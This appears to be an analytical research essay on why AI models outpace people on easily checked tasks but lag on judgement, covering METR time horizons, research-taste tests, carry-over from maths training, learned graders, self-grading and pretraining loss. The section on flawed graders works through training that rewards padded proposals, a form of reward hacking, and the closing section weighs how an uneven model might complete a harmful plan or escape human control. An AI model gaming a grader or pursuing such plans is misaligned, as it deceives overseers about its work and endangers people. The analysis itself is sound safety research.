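The most direct figure for the gap is Greenblatt's estimate that time horizons are about 20 times longer on easily checked software tasks than on METR's standard set. Converting that ratio into hours requires a time horizon on the standard set. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6, the best model METR had measured when Greenblatt was writing. The model completed about half of the tasks that take a person 12 hours (95% interval 5.3 to 66 hours).

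Twenty times 12 hours is 240 hours, or six working weeks. The same calculation at the ends of the interval gives a little under three weeks and about eight months. Greenblatt's range for early March 2026 was one month to several years.

He based this partly on two software projects that he thought would take people 3 to 30 person-years. He spent an hour or two writing guidance, then left the models to work mostly alone. On each project they produced what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. One of their programs came close to or beat a large commercial-scale product in some respects, but it had bugs and missing features. The code was low quality. The models tended to stop too early and set poor priorities, though none of these mistakes was fatal.

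A good test suite could produce a 20-fold difference. Suppose a model makes a project-ruining mistake at random about once in every 17 hours' worth of human work. It has a 50% chance of finishing a 12-hour task, so its time horizon is 12 hours. If tests let it catch and repair 95% of those mistakes, unrepaired mistakes become 20 times rarer and its time horizon grows to 240 hours. At 99%, the time horizon is 1,200 hours. If the model could repair every mistake, its time horizon would have no limit, which is why Greenblatt expects time horizons on these tasks to grow faster and faster.

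Random mistakes can't be the whole explanation, though. If they were, the tasks a model completes 90% of the time would be about a seventh as long as those it completes half the time. In the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt expected a far bigger difference by the end of 2026, with task lengths of years or decades at 50% but closer to hours or days at 90%. Some tasks must therefore contain an obstacle that the model can't get past however often it tries. A need for new ideas is one likely obstacle, and he limits the 20-fold estimate to tasks that don't require many of them.

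The estimate remains one person's judgement from a handful of projects. METR's later tests point the same way but don't quantify the gap. METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic and on a version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. It still thought the model was unlikely to be able to automate AI research fully. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on METR's updated set of tasks, models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish work that takes a person about a week, and that the length of work models can finish doubles every 3.6 months.

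### Ordinary work inside AI companies

Models do much worse on the everyday work of AI companies than on METR's tasks, according to the companies' own figures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue.

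*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports success rates that OpenAI published in November. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model for its users.

The forecast expects AI to be strong at writing code, but only as far as somebody can test that code, so weaker results on inference code don't necessarily contradict it. Inference code has to be fast as well as correct, often on many computers at once, and such software is hard to build one small piece at a time. Watching a training run may also be easier than writing inference code. The tasks differ in both difficulty and how easily they can be checked, so these figures can't separate the two effects.

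In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses the OpenAI data and similar figures from Google to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do. He compares the lengths of tasks that models complete 80% of the time. He calculates that benchmarks imply a length 33 times what OpenAI finds in its own work with comparable models, and 41 times what Google finds. For the leading model on 1 September, benchmarks implied nearly 27 hours, which he compares with about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

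Greenblatt estimated only a two- to threefold difference between METR's tasks and ordinary work at AI companies. Much of the disagreement could come from using an 80% success threshold instead of 50%. Some real tasks are impossible for any model, for example because it lacks a password or the request makes no sense. A few of these can greatly lower an 80% figure while barely affecting a 50% one.

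A model that fails only through random mistakes and completes half of all 10-hour tasks would complete 80% of 3.2-hour tasks. If 15% of tasks at every length were impossible for it, its 50% time horizon would fall only from 10 hours to 7.7, but its 80% time horizon would fall from 3.2 hours to 52 minutes. If more than 20% of tasks were impossible, it would have no 80% time horizon, even if it completed every other task.

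Naam addresses this objection in an addendum. Another weakness is that METR did not measure the benchmark figures he uses; he reconstructed them from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. His figures are still a useful warning for anyone who needs work done reliably, but they don't separate the effect of work being hard to check from the effects of missing access, unclear requests and difficulty. They are better evidence of how useful agents are in an office than of how checking affects their skills.

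### METR's tests of judgement

METR has begun to test judgement more directly. Its 20 November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's standard set. Newsroom America, summarising an MIT Technology Review article, describes two tasks that depend heavily on judgement.

In the evaluation-design task, METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The arguments probably come from the Language Model Conceptual Argumentation dataset, which METR (2026) also used to test Claude Opus 5.5.

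Designing an evaluation requires coming up with a good idea, whereas scoring an argument only requires recognising one. Weakness at scoring matters beyond philosophy, because models that can't recognise good work make poor learned graders.

Two second-hand accounts of the result for evaluation design seem to conflict. Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, when models a year ago were "clearly below the bar". Faisal, writing about the same update, says no model cleared the bar. They could both be right if METR's bar for a competent attempt is lower than its bar for a design that its staff would want to use. In that case, models have improved a lot in a year but have not yet produced anything useful.

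It would also help to know how often people succeed, because a score of zero means much more if they usually do. If METR's staff found only one in ten human proposals useful, 20 equally good proposals from a model would all fail about 12% of the time.

METR saw the same contrast within a single model in June. It gave Claude Mythos 5 its 38 hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved. On a separate open-ended research task, the model chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR's tasks could not establish an upper limit on the model's software skill, so the gap was at least as wide as these results suggest.

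Models are better at some other hard-to-check work. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, tested models on jobs its staff do, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

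An Epoch researcher had tried something similar in February, and the models failed every task. The 0% and 65% scores aren't directly comparable, because the second test gave partial credit and covered more kinds of work. A plan that meets two-thirds of the requirements may still be unusable. Still, the 65% shows that models can do a fair part of this work, so they have some of the skill but lag in how well they do it.

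### Choosing between research proposals

Baig and colleagues' TASTE, in which models choose between pairs of AI safety proposals, is the closest thing to a direct test of research judgement. The best model agrees with the experts on 60% of pairs. Guessing would score 50%, and even people would score only an estimated 77%, so it is fairer to judge the model on the range between those two figures, where it is a little over a third of the way up.

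Even 60% may be an overestimate, because TASTE has only 92 pairs. That score means about 55 correct choices, while guessing would give 46 on average and usually between 37 and 55. If several models take the test, the best will probably beat 50% by luck alone. A test would need about 200 pairs to distinguish a model that is right 60% of the time from one that guesses.

In November 2026 Sarah Wang ran the test again with newer models. Two scored near 50%, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below 50%. These results don't show steady progress towards 77%. A model that was right 65% of the time would score 50% or less in well under 1% of attempts, so it is unlikely that all three models had improved a lot and scored this low by chance.

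A model can score below 50% even if it can partly tell good proposals from bad ones. It might consistently pick proposals with a quality the experts dislike, such as ambition at the expense of a workable plan. The experts could also be wrong about some pairs. TASTE measures agreement with experienced researchers because nobody knows yet which proposals would have produced useful results, and the researchers' judgment is the best substitute available.

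AI did far better at a different kind of safety research. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues published *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* in August 2026, the same month as TASTE. They had AI agents at Anthropic work on ten failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

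Each of those failures could be measured, so an agent could try a method, see whether the failure became rarer and try again. A model choosing between two proposals has no such measurement. Both studies are about AI safety research, so models have presumably read the same literature for both, and companies have similar commercial reasons to care about both. A shortage of data or commercial interest is therefore a less likely explanation for the difference than it would be in a comparison of code with business strategy, and the difference in checking is a more likely one.

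The comparison still isn't a controlled experiment, since the studies used different setups and asked for different things. A good measurement also lets agents discard dozens of bad ideas and keep a good one, so they could beat the researchers overall even if most of their ideas were worse. That is a real benefit of checkable work, but it means the agents could win without having better judgement than the researchers. A direct test would give agents the same ten problems but hide the measurements until they had committed to one idea each.

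### Putting unevenness into one number

All these tests use different scales, which makes it hard to say how uneven a model is overall. The index that Morris and colleagues proposed is an attempt to solve this. It first converts each score into a distance from the human average:

z_i = (x_i − μ_i) / σ_i

Here x_i is the model's score on task i, μ_i is the average human score and σ_i is the standard deviation of human scores. A z of 1 means that the model is one standard deviation above the average person. The method cuts off anything above 3 or below −3, so that one extreme score doesn't dominate. The index J is then the standard deviation of the model's own z values over N tasks:

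J = √( (1/N) × Σ (z_i − z̄)² )

z̄ is the average of the z values. J is 0 if the model is equally far above or below people on every task, and it can't exceed 3.

Morris and colleagues worked through an example with two Google models and two tasks. The tasks are AIME 2025, a school mathematics competition, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples.

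| Model | z, mathematics | z, visual puzzles | Average z | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

The newer model is better at both tasks, and it is less uneven because it improved more on the puzzles. Morris and colleagues present this only as an illustration of the method, so it is not evidence that AI is becoming less uneven.

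With two tasks, J is half the distance between the two z values, so it depends entirely on the choice of tasks. Adding two hard-to-check tasks on which both models scored one standard deviation below the human average would raise J from 1.30 to 1.35, even with the same scores on the original tasks. Both original tasks also have answer keys, so the example compares one checkable task with another and can't reveal a gap between checkable and hard-to-check work, however large.

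The tests' maximum scores are another problem. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 14.25 out of 15 on the mathematics competition, and a perfect score would raise its z only from 2.29 to 2.50. A perfect score on the puzzles would give a z of 1.57. As models approach full marks on both, J has to move towards 0.47, regardless of how their other skills change.

Harder tests would help, but the cut-off at 3 creates a similar ceiling. A model that is slightly better than nearly everyone at mathematics and a model that can settle century-old conjectures might both get a 3, so the index would miss further growth in the skills forecast to grow fastest. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that the limit is somewhat arbitrary and suggest an alternative based on medians. A useful version of the index would need dozens of tasks, many of them hard to check, with human scores for each. These scores are expensive to collect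 for tasks that take people weeks.

### Which way the gap is moving

Even with better data, the size of the gap would depend on how it is measured. If a model's time horizon is 20 hours on one kind of work and 1 hour on another, and both double, the difference grows from 19 hours to 38. But the ratio is still 20, and the weaker skill is still the same number of months behind. People can therefore disagree about whether the gap is widening or stable even when they use the same data.

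The gap is best measured in months here, because the three views disagree mainly about how long the lag will last. Measured this way, the gap widens unless judgement improves at least as fast as checkable skills. Greenblatt suspects that judgement mostly follows pretraining, which he thinks improves two to three times more slowly than AI overall. If so, judgement makes four to six months' worth of progress each year and falls another six to eight months behind. He also expected pretraining to be unusually fast in 2026, which would have slowed or stopped the widening.

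Tests of judgement give conflicting results. METR's ratings of evaluation design rose within a year, and so did Anthropic's internal measure of how well Claude picks the next step in an investigation, but newer models did no better than older ones on TASTE. Naam thinks the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing every month, because the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete reliably grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implied. But he is comparing measurements with a projection, so an error in the projection could explain part of the apparent widening.

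The gap probably widened in 2026. Within a year AI went from matching a skilled person's day of optimisation work to far exceeding it, and then settled some of the most famous problems in mathematics. Judgement would have had to improve extraordinarily fast to keep up, and no test shows that it did. But this conclusion is weak, because it rests partly on a lack of good measurements. Nobody has yet tested several generations of models on the same hard-to-check tasks, with enough tasks to detect a moderate improvement. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers behind the November update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

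## Whether gains carry over and whether more tasks can be made checkable

How long the lag lasts depends largely on whether models can get better at hard-to-check work without years of practice in the real world. They might if training on mathematics and code also improves other skills, if developers learn to grade work that has no right answer, or if better pretraining improves judgement along with everything else. Amodei says Anthropic already sees carry-over from checkable tasks. Reed doubts that carry-over or artificial grading will go far, and Greenblatt suspects that good judgement comes mostly from pretraining or from practice in the relevant field.

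### Training on mathematics and testing on other tasks

A simple way to measure carry-over is as a ratio:

carry-over ratio = gain on untrained tasks / gain on trained tasks

A ratio of 100% means that untrained tasks improve as much as the trained ones, and a negative ratio means that training made the model worse at the untrained tasks.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) used a ratio of this kind in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They trained a 14-billion-parameter model only on mathematics problems, rewarding correct answers, and tested it on other subjects. The carry-over ratio was about 80% for other reasoning tasks, such as science questions and code, and 29% for tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions.

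Both figures depend heavily on a few low starting scores, because the ratio uses proportional gains, in which a rise from 10% to 20% counts as a 100% gain. Mathematics scores rose by an average of 176% on this measure. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, the model's score rose from 10% to 28.2%, a gain of 182%. The other three tests that need little reasoning rose by only 1% to 14%. Leaving out CoQA lowers the ratio for that group from 29% to about 5%, and leaving out one planning test lowers the ratio for other reasoning tasks from about 80% to 15%.

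The training method also made a large difference. When Huan and colleagues trained the same model to imitate a larger model's correct solutions, it improved almost as much at mathematics, but its average on the tasks that need little reasoning fell from 45.7% to 21.1%. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports a similar contrast. It also reports that reinforcement learning on mathematics led to only limited gains in other areas.

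All of Huan and colleagues' tests have right answers, including the ones that need little reasoning. The experiment therefore measures how well gains carry over from one checkable subject to others, and provides little evidence about work that is hard to check.

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, came closer to testing that. They trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter model with the same algorithm and 5,000 prompts each, varying only the prompts and the source of the reward. Some copies practised competition mathematics, and others answered open-ended requests. The reward came either from an automatic checker or from a grader trained on many human preferences between answers. Two of the tests, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, measure how often a judge model prefers the tested model's answers to open-ended requests over a reference model's answers.

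| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, automatic checker | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics, learned grader | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Open-ended requests, learned grader | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Training on mathematics with a checker added 8 percentage points in mathematics and nearly 26 on AlpacaEval 2. That is a carry-over ratio of over 300%, but it mostly reflects the tests' very different scales. A more useful measure compares the gain from mathematics training with the gain from training directly on open-ended requests. Direct training added 57 points on AlpacaEval 2, so mathematics training achieved 45% of that gain, and on Arena-Hard it achieved 71% of the gain from direct training.

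Those effects are large, but they may not continue with more training. Another model of the same size, trained on 46 times as many questions with checkable answers, scored only 30.3% and 65.0% on the two open-ended tests, so the extra practice added almost nothing there. One likely reason is that the original model had only been pretrained and had never learned to answer requests properly. Almost any reinforcement learning might teach it to give a complete and orderly answer, and it only needs to learn that once.

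Gains carried over more strongly in the other direction. The model that practised open-ended requests got 93% of the benefit of direct training on MATH500 without seeing any answer keys. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good learned grader's scores may already reflect correctness.

Models seem to need a reward for correct answers to improve through reinforcement learning, at least on the synthetic reasoning problems tested in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026). When the reward was random or depended only on an answer's format, accuracy stayed near the original 34%.

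These experiments support a modest version of Amodei's claim. Practice on checkable tasks improves some work that is harder to check, but the improvement levelled off early in the only experiment that could detect levelling off. The models were small, and answering a request well is very different from choosing a research programme.

Even a substantial carry-over ratio would not close the gap by itself. At a ratio of 29%, a year of progress in mathematics would produce roughly three and a half months of progress elsewhere, so the weaker skills would improve but keep falling further behind. They could still become good enough to be useful, which may matter more to a company than whether they catch up.

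A decisive experiment would start with a leading model that is already a good assistant. Researchers would train copies on increasing amounts of mathematics and code, train another copy directly on experts' research decisions, and test them all on several hundred research choices. If the copies trained on mathematics and code kept improving at these choices with more training, and got most of the benefit of direct training, that would be strong evidence against Reed's first premise. If they levelled off early, as the small models did, companies would need to train judgement some other way.

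### Turning opinions into rewards

The obvious alternative is to train on the hard-to-check work itself, which requires a grade for every attempt. Many developers now get these grades from written criteria. Suppose a company wants a model to give better advice to tenants whose landlords won't return a deposit:

1. An expert writes a list of things a good reply should do, with a weight for each. The reply might get 3 points for giving the deadline for a claim, 3 for explaining what evidence to collect, 2 for suggesting a letter to the landlord first and 2 for not inventing any laws.
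2. The model writes 16 replies to the same request.
3. A second model, the learned grader, reads each reply and decides whether it meets each criterion.
4. The training system adds up the points. A reply that does everything except suggest the letter gets 8 out of 10, or a reward of 0.8.
5. The training algorithm makes replies with above-average rewards more likely, just as it does with programs that pass their tests.

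It is much easier to check whether a reply gives the deadline than to judge whether it is good advice, so the list turns one hard judgement into several easier ones. It also gives partial credit, which helps a model that can't yet write a complete answer. Somebody has to know what belongs on the list, though. That is realistic for a tenancy dispute, where lawyers broadly agree on what a client should do, but much less so for a new research idea, whose most important strength or weakness may be something nobody has thought of.

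Developers can also avoid writing a list. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) bases rewards for open-ended writing on a reference answer, and *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) trains a grader to recognise expert writing. Yin and colleagues' grader gave each answer a single overall score.

Practice with the learned grader raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 4.3% to 61.2%, twice what practice on mathematics with a checker achieved. Training with a smaller grader, of 3 billion parameters, raised the score to 54.0% and gave slightly better results on Arena-Hard than the larger grader did. More practice on open-ended requests kept helping, whereas most of the gains in mathematics came within the first 1,000 prompts. Further training of this kind may therefore bring substantial gains.

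However, a model also gave the final scores. If it shares a weakness with the grader used in training, such as scoring long answers with many headings too highly, training could exploit both. Yin and colleagues checked for this by discounting the effect of length and formatting on Arena-Hard scores. The model trained on open-ended requests still led the one trained on mathematics, by 77.0% to 62.8%. This rules out the most obvious shared weakness, but the scoring model and the grader could share others that nobody has looked for.

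### What training does with a flawed grader

Suppose a company trains a model to write research proposals, with a grader that scores them on ten criteria such as "states a hypothesis" and "discusses risks". In a group of 16 proposals, 12 are ordinary and meet six of the criteria. The other four devote a sentence to each criterion but have no workable idea, and the grader gives them 9 out of 10. Experts would give the ordinary proposals 6 and the padded ones 4.

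The group's average grade is 6.75 with a standard deviation of 1.3, so the training formula gives the padded proposals about +1.7 and the ordinary ones about −0.6. These scores match those in the earlier example, where four of 16 programs passed their tests, so training reinforces the padding as strongly as it would reinforce working code.

| Share of padded proposals | Average grade from the grader | Average grade from experts |
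|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6.75 | 5.5 |
| 50% | 7.5 | 5.0 |
| 100% | 9.0 | 4.0 |

This looks like success in the training data because the grade rises steadily, even though the proposals are getting worse. The company would only discover the decline by asking experts who had nothing to do with the criteria.

This could have happened even if the grader ranked all the ordinary proposals perfectly, because it could still have failed on a kind of proposal that was rare before training. Training favors whatever gets a high grade, so it makes those rare cases common. A grader's accuracy on ordinary work is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy during training.

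*Aligning Autoresearch* describes how models trained to write without a reliable checker tend to produce fluent text of low quality. It also describes a point at which its grader could no longer distinguish the model's writing from human writing. The model may have become as good as the human experts, or the grader may have been unable to detect the remaining differences. The paper also tests additional rewards, computed by a program, for shifts in the surface form of the text.

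Flawed rewards also cause problems in checkable work. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic has thousands of training environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents of its models misbehaving. If a company with that much experience still uses flawed environments, it will probably make more mistakes when setting criteria for work its own experts disagree about.

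Developers can limit the damage by stopping early, as DeepSeek did with its helpfulness grader, or by updating the grader as the model finds new ways to exploit it. But stopping early also limits what the model can learn, because RLVR gets much of its power from running for thousands of steps against a checker that stays reliable. Training of that length isn't possible with a grader that fails after 400 steps.

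Developers could fairly easily test how far graders can take a model. They could train it on some kind of expert work for as long as they would train it on mathematics, and ask outside experts to compare its work blind at regular intervals. If the experts' ratings kept rising with the grader's, a shortage of checkers would no longer be a good reason to expect a long lag in that field. If the experts' ratings peaked early and then fell, further progress would depend on better graders. Experts' opinions of research directions are unreliable, so the best test there would be to have a grader rank real projects before they began and compare its ranking with the results. That would take years, unless companies have kept good records of finished projects.

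### Models that grade themselves

If models could grade their own work reliably, companies would not need an expert in every field to do it. Qi and colleagues' study, published in June 2026, shows how far this works under strict conditions. Each model got puzzles without answers and had to produce all of its own training signals. To solve a puzzle, the model had to work out from people's statements which of them always tell the truth and which always lie.

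Qi and colleagues asked each model to judge every solution several times and kept only the clear verdicts. The model then learned to prefer solutions it had judged correct. One round improved a 4-billion-parameter model from 31.0% to 40.7%. Repeating the process and moving from easier to harder puzzles raised its score to 44.8%, or about 62% of the improvement that an answer key made possible.

The gains depended heavily on model size. A 1-billion-parameter model barely improved, from 7.8% to 8.4%, presumably because its verdicts were too unreliable to learn from. A 12-billion-parameter model, which revised its solutions in response to its own criticism, reached 52.8%, compared with 53.6% for training with the answer key. So a larger model could almost replace the outside checker, although this took a lot of computation.

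This gives some support to the short-lag view, but the puzzles are unusually well suited to self-checking. A model can check a proposed solution by testing each statement for a contradiction, and larger models make fewer mistakes when they do this. Nobody has a similar procedure for judging whether a research direction is promising. On more realistic reasoning problems, Qi and colleagues found modest gains from self-grading, and scores sometimes fell.

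Self-grading could still help if models learn to recognise good work before they can produce it. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found this pattern in simple factual knowledge. They invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, and trained eight open models on ten wordings of each. At every stage they asked a model either to supply the answer or to say whether a proposed one was right.

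All the models learned to check facts before they learned to recall them. For a while, a model could reliably confirm the right cure when given it but could almost never name it unprompted. Most models closed the gap with more training. When training moved on to unrelated facts, the models' recall of the old ones collapsed, but their recognition declined much more slowly. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash similarly recognised some stock prices and basketball scores that they could not recall.

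Song and colleagues, by contrast, found that filtering answers to trivia questions hardly helped. The two findings are compatible, because a model that can recognise the right cure but almost never names it will have almost no correct attempts to select. Its ability to recognise the cure becomes useful only when a person, a search engine or another model suggests the right answer. In research, that would favour using models to sort through ideas from many sources over having them grade only their own.

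Davidson and colleagues also trained models on changed answers to factual questions. The models switched to giving the new answers, but when asked, they accepted both the old and new answers as correct. People writing about a new finding rarely state which older claims it replaces. A model that grades research proposals could therefore keep approving ideas that later work has overturned, even if it would never suggest them itself.

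Facts are the easiest case, because there is a definite answer to recognise. Davidson and colleagues distinguish them from computational problems, such as sudokus, and from matters of taste, such as writing, where people can recognise great work without being able to produce it. Research judgement has something in common with all three. If models learned to recognise good research before they could produce it, as they do with facts, they should already be much better at choosing between proposals than at writing them. Their results on TASTE are close to guessing, which gives little sign of that. If a model reached the human level on TASTE while its own proposals were still poor, that would be good evidence that recognition comes first in research too, and developers would have a grader worth training against.

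### Faster progress in pretraining

Pretraining may avoid the problem of grading altogether. Each prediction is very easy to check because the actual next token is always available, and a model that gets better at predicting it usually improves at many other things too.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the usual measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns some probability to "chocolate" coming next. Doing this for every token in a text, and averaging, gives the pretraining loss:

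loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p_i

N is the number of tokens and p_i is the probability the model gave token i before seeing it. If the model gave "chocolate" a probability of 50%, that token contributes 0.69 to the sum. At 25% it contributes 1.39, so a lower loss means better prediction. Researchers also call the loss log-perplexity.

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's models going back to GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most other methods in AI only harness the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor on an enormous amount of text. He wants companies to use the measure to set shared limits on AI development.

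Two days later, METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which analysed the data for 13 models that OpenAI had tested on the same sample of its own code. Their loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or seven times as fast. The typical probability that a model gave to the right token grew by about 2% a year at the old rate and grows by about 17% a year at the new one.

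If better prediction brings better judgement, this is some of the strongest evidence for a short lag. But the acceleration may not last. The pseudonymous writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. When it fixed the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research and a large stock of unused computing power all at once. On this view, the steep part of the curve is mostly OpenAI catching up, and the rate should fall again.

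The history of the curve fits this well. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training. Mowshowitz reports Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. He doubts this, but OpenAI has acknowledged that its sample of text was small. Another year of data should show whether the new rate will last.

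### Whether better prediction brings better judgement

Loss can stay the same while a model becomes much more capable. In a reply to Pachocki, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures from Kaplan's post, which uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

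| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 is the best of the four at predicting text, but it scores well below o3, which had much more reinforcement learning. Kaplan concludes that loss sets something like a minimum for a model's capability but no maximum.

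Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much of models' progress happens without a reduction in loss. Using data from 19 open-weight reasoning models, he fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on the Epoch index from its loss and release date. At the same loss, a model released a year later scored about 6.9 points higher. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of their progress (95% interval 35% to 75%) came without any reduction in loss. The result was similar whether he measured loss on code or on web pages, which answers one of Ord's worries about OpenAI's data.

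The other half of the progress, about 6.4 points a year, was associated with lower loss. If judgement improved only through pretraining, it would therefore improve about half as fast as AI overall. That is close to Greenblatt's guess that pretraining improves two to three times more slowly than AI overall.

But the Epoch index combines benchmarks, most of which are checkable. As expected, Kaplan's and Ivanov's figures show that reinforcement learning raises scores on checkable tasks without lowering the loss, but they don't show how it affects judgement.

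Loss is also a very blunt measure of any one skill. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on good research judgement, such as the word in a paper that reveals which experiment the researchers tried next. If a model doubles the probability it gives to each of these tokens, its loss falls by only 0.0007, less than one two-hundredth of the amount by which the loss of OpenAI's models now falls in a year. Judgement could therefore improve enormously with hardly any effect on loss, and a sharp fall in loss need not mean that judgement has improved. In an experiment on facts, Davidson and colleagues similarly found that loss did not show when models could recognise a fact but not yet recall it.

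Pretraining can also only teach judgement that shows up in text. Ord's argument that imitation levels off near the top of the human range applies here, as does Reed's point that people seldom write down the steps behind their decisions. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) found that data mattered more than anything else they tested. They trained small models with combinations of training methods and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better model designs. Patel and Han warn that data quality may matter less in large models and that progress could stall if companies run out of useful text.

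Their finding also suggests how skill at checkable work might eventually improve judgement. A company can test whether a new dataset helps by training small models on it and comparing their scores, and agents are already good at running such experiments. Patel and Han report Greenblatt's observation that automated researchers could have found many past data improvements this way. Better data would lower the next model's loss, which might improve its judgement even if the agents that chose the data had very little judgement themselves.

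The models in Kaplan's table offer a good test of whether it would. If judgement comes mostly from pretraining, GPT-4.5 should beat o3 on hard-to-check work, even though o3 is far ahead on benchmarks. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which have nearly the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140, should all have about the same judgement. If o3 and the later Sonnets have better judgement, reinforcement learning on mostly checkable tasks would be the more likely cause, which would support Amodei's view. The test would need a few hundred research choices with reliable answers, but no new training.

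So far there is only one weak result. GPT-6.2 Astra has a far lower loss than GPT-5.2, but it scored below 50% on TASTE. The test is small, so the low score could be partly bad luck, but one would expect a higher score if the faster progress in pretraining were already producing better research judgement.

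## What it means for warning signs

If AI's judgement keeps lagging behind its checkable skills, AI could become dangerous while still making mistakes that a sensible person would avoid. Its weaknesses might give people time to react, or they might lead people to underestimate it.

### Two arguments about reaction time

The reassuring argument is that AI's greatest strengths appear first in skills that are easy to test, so people will have warning of them. A model with poor judgement also needs people to choose its goals and catch its bad plans, and those people can stop it. AI's judgement would have to catch up before it could run a laboratory by itself, and that improvement would take time and show up in tests.

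The same uneven profile also gives reason to worry. An attempt to break into a computer either succeeds or fails, and many attempts to improve an AI system produce a score. Hacking and AI development, two of the skills that matter most for risk, are therefore fairly easy to check, and models could become superhuman at them early. Anyone who judged such a model by its weakest work would underestimate the risk.

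Weak skills could also improve without anyone noticing. As the experiment with 14 requirements showed, pass-or-fail tests can hide years of progress before their scores change quickly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) says one limitation of its safety case is that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

People on both sides could agree about what a model can do today. They disagree mainly about how far weakness at one skill limits the harm a model can do with another.

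### Floor and spikes

Morris and colleagues recommend tracking both a model's general floor and its spikes. Companies' safety frameworks mostly focus on spikes, such as skill at hacking or making biological weapons. But a complicated attack requires reasoning, coding and specialist knowledge together, so a rising floor may be an earlier sign of danger. Tracking only the floor would also be a mistake, because a spike could go unnoticed.

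Suppose a harmful plan has five steps, each needing a different skill, and the model must get all five right.

| Model | Success rate on each step | Average | Chance of completing the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven | 99% on four, 10% on one | 81% | 10% |
| Even | 60% on all five | 60% | 8% |
| Uneven, after its weakest skill improves | 99% on four, 90% on one | 97% | 86% |
| Even, after one skill improves | 60% on four, 90% on one | 66% | 12% |

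The uneven model starts out about as harmless as the even one, which supports the reassuring argument. But it needs to improve at only one skill to become dangerous, while the even model needs to improve at all five. Being weak at one skill can therefore give real protection that disappears quickly.

Morris and colleagues say that a very uneven system is arguably less likely to escape human control, because it depends on people to make up for its weaknesses. This is less reassuring if those people are criminals, because a criminal with good judgement could do the fifth step and leave the other four to the model.

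The model could also try again. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the model has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. The reassuring argument is much stronger when a failed attempt alerts someone who can prevent the next one.

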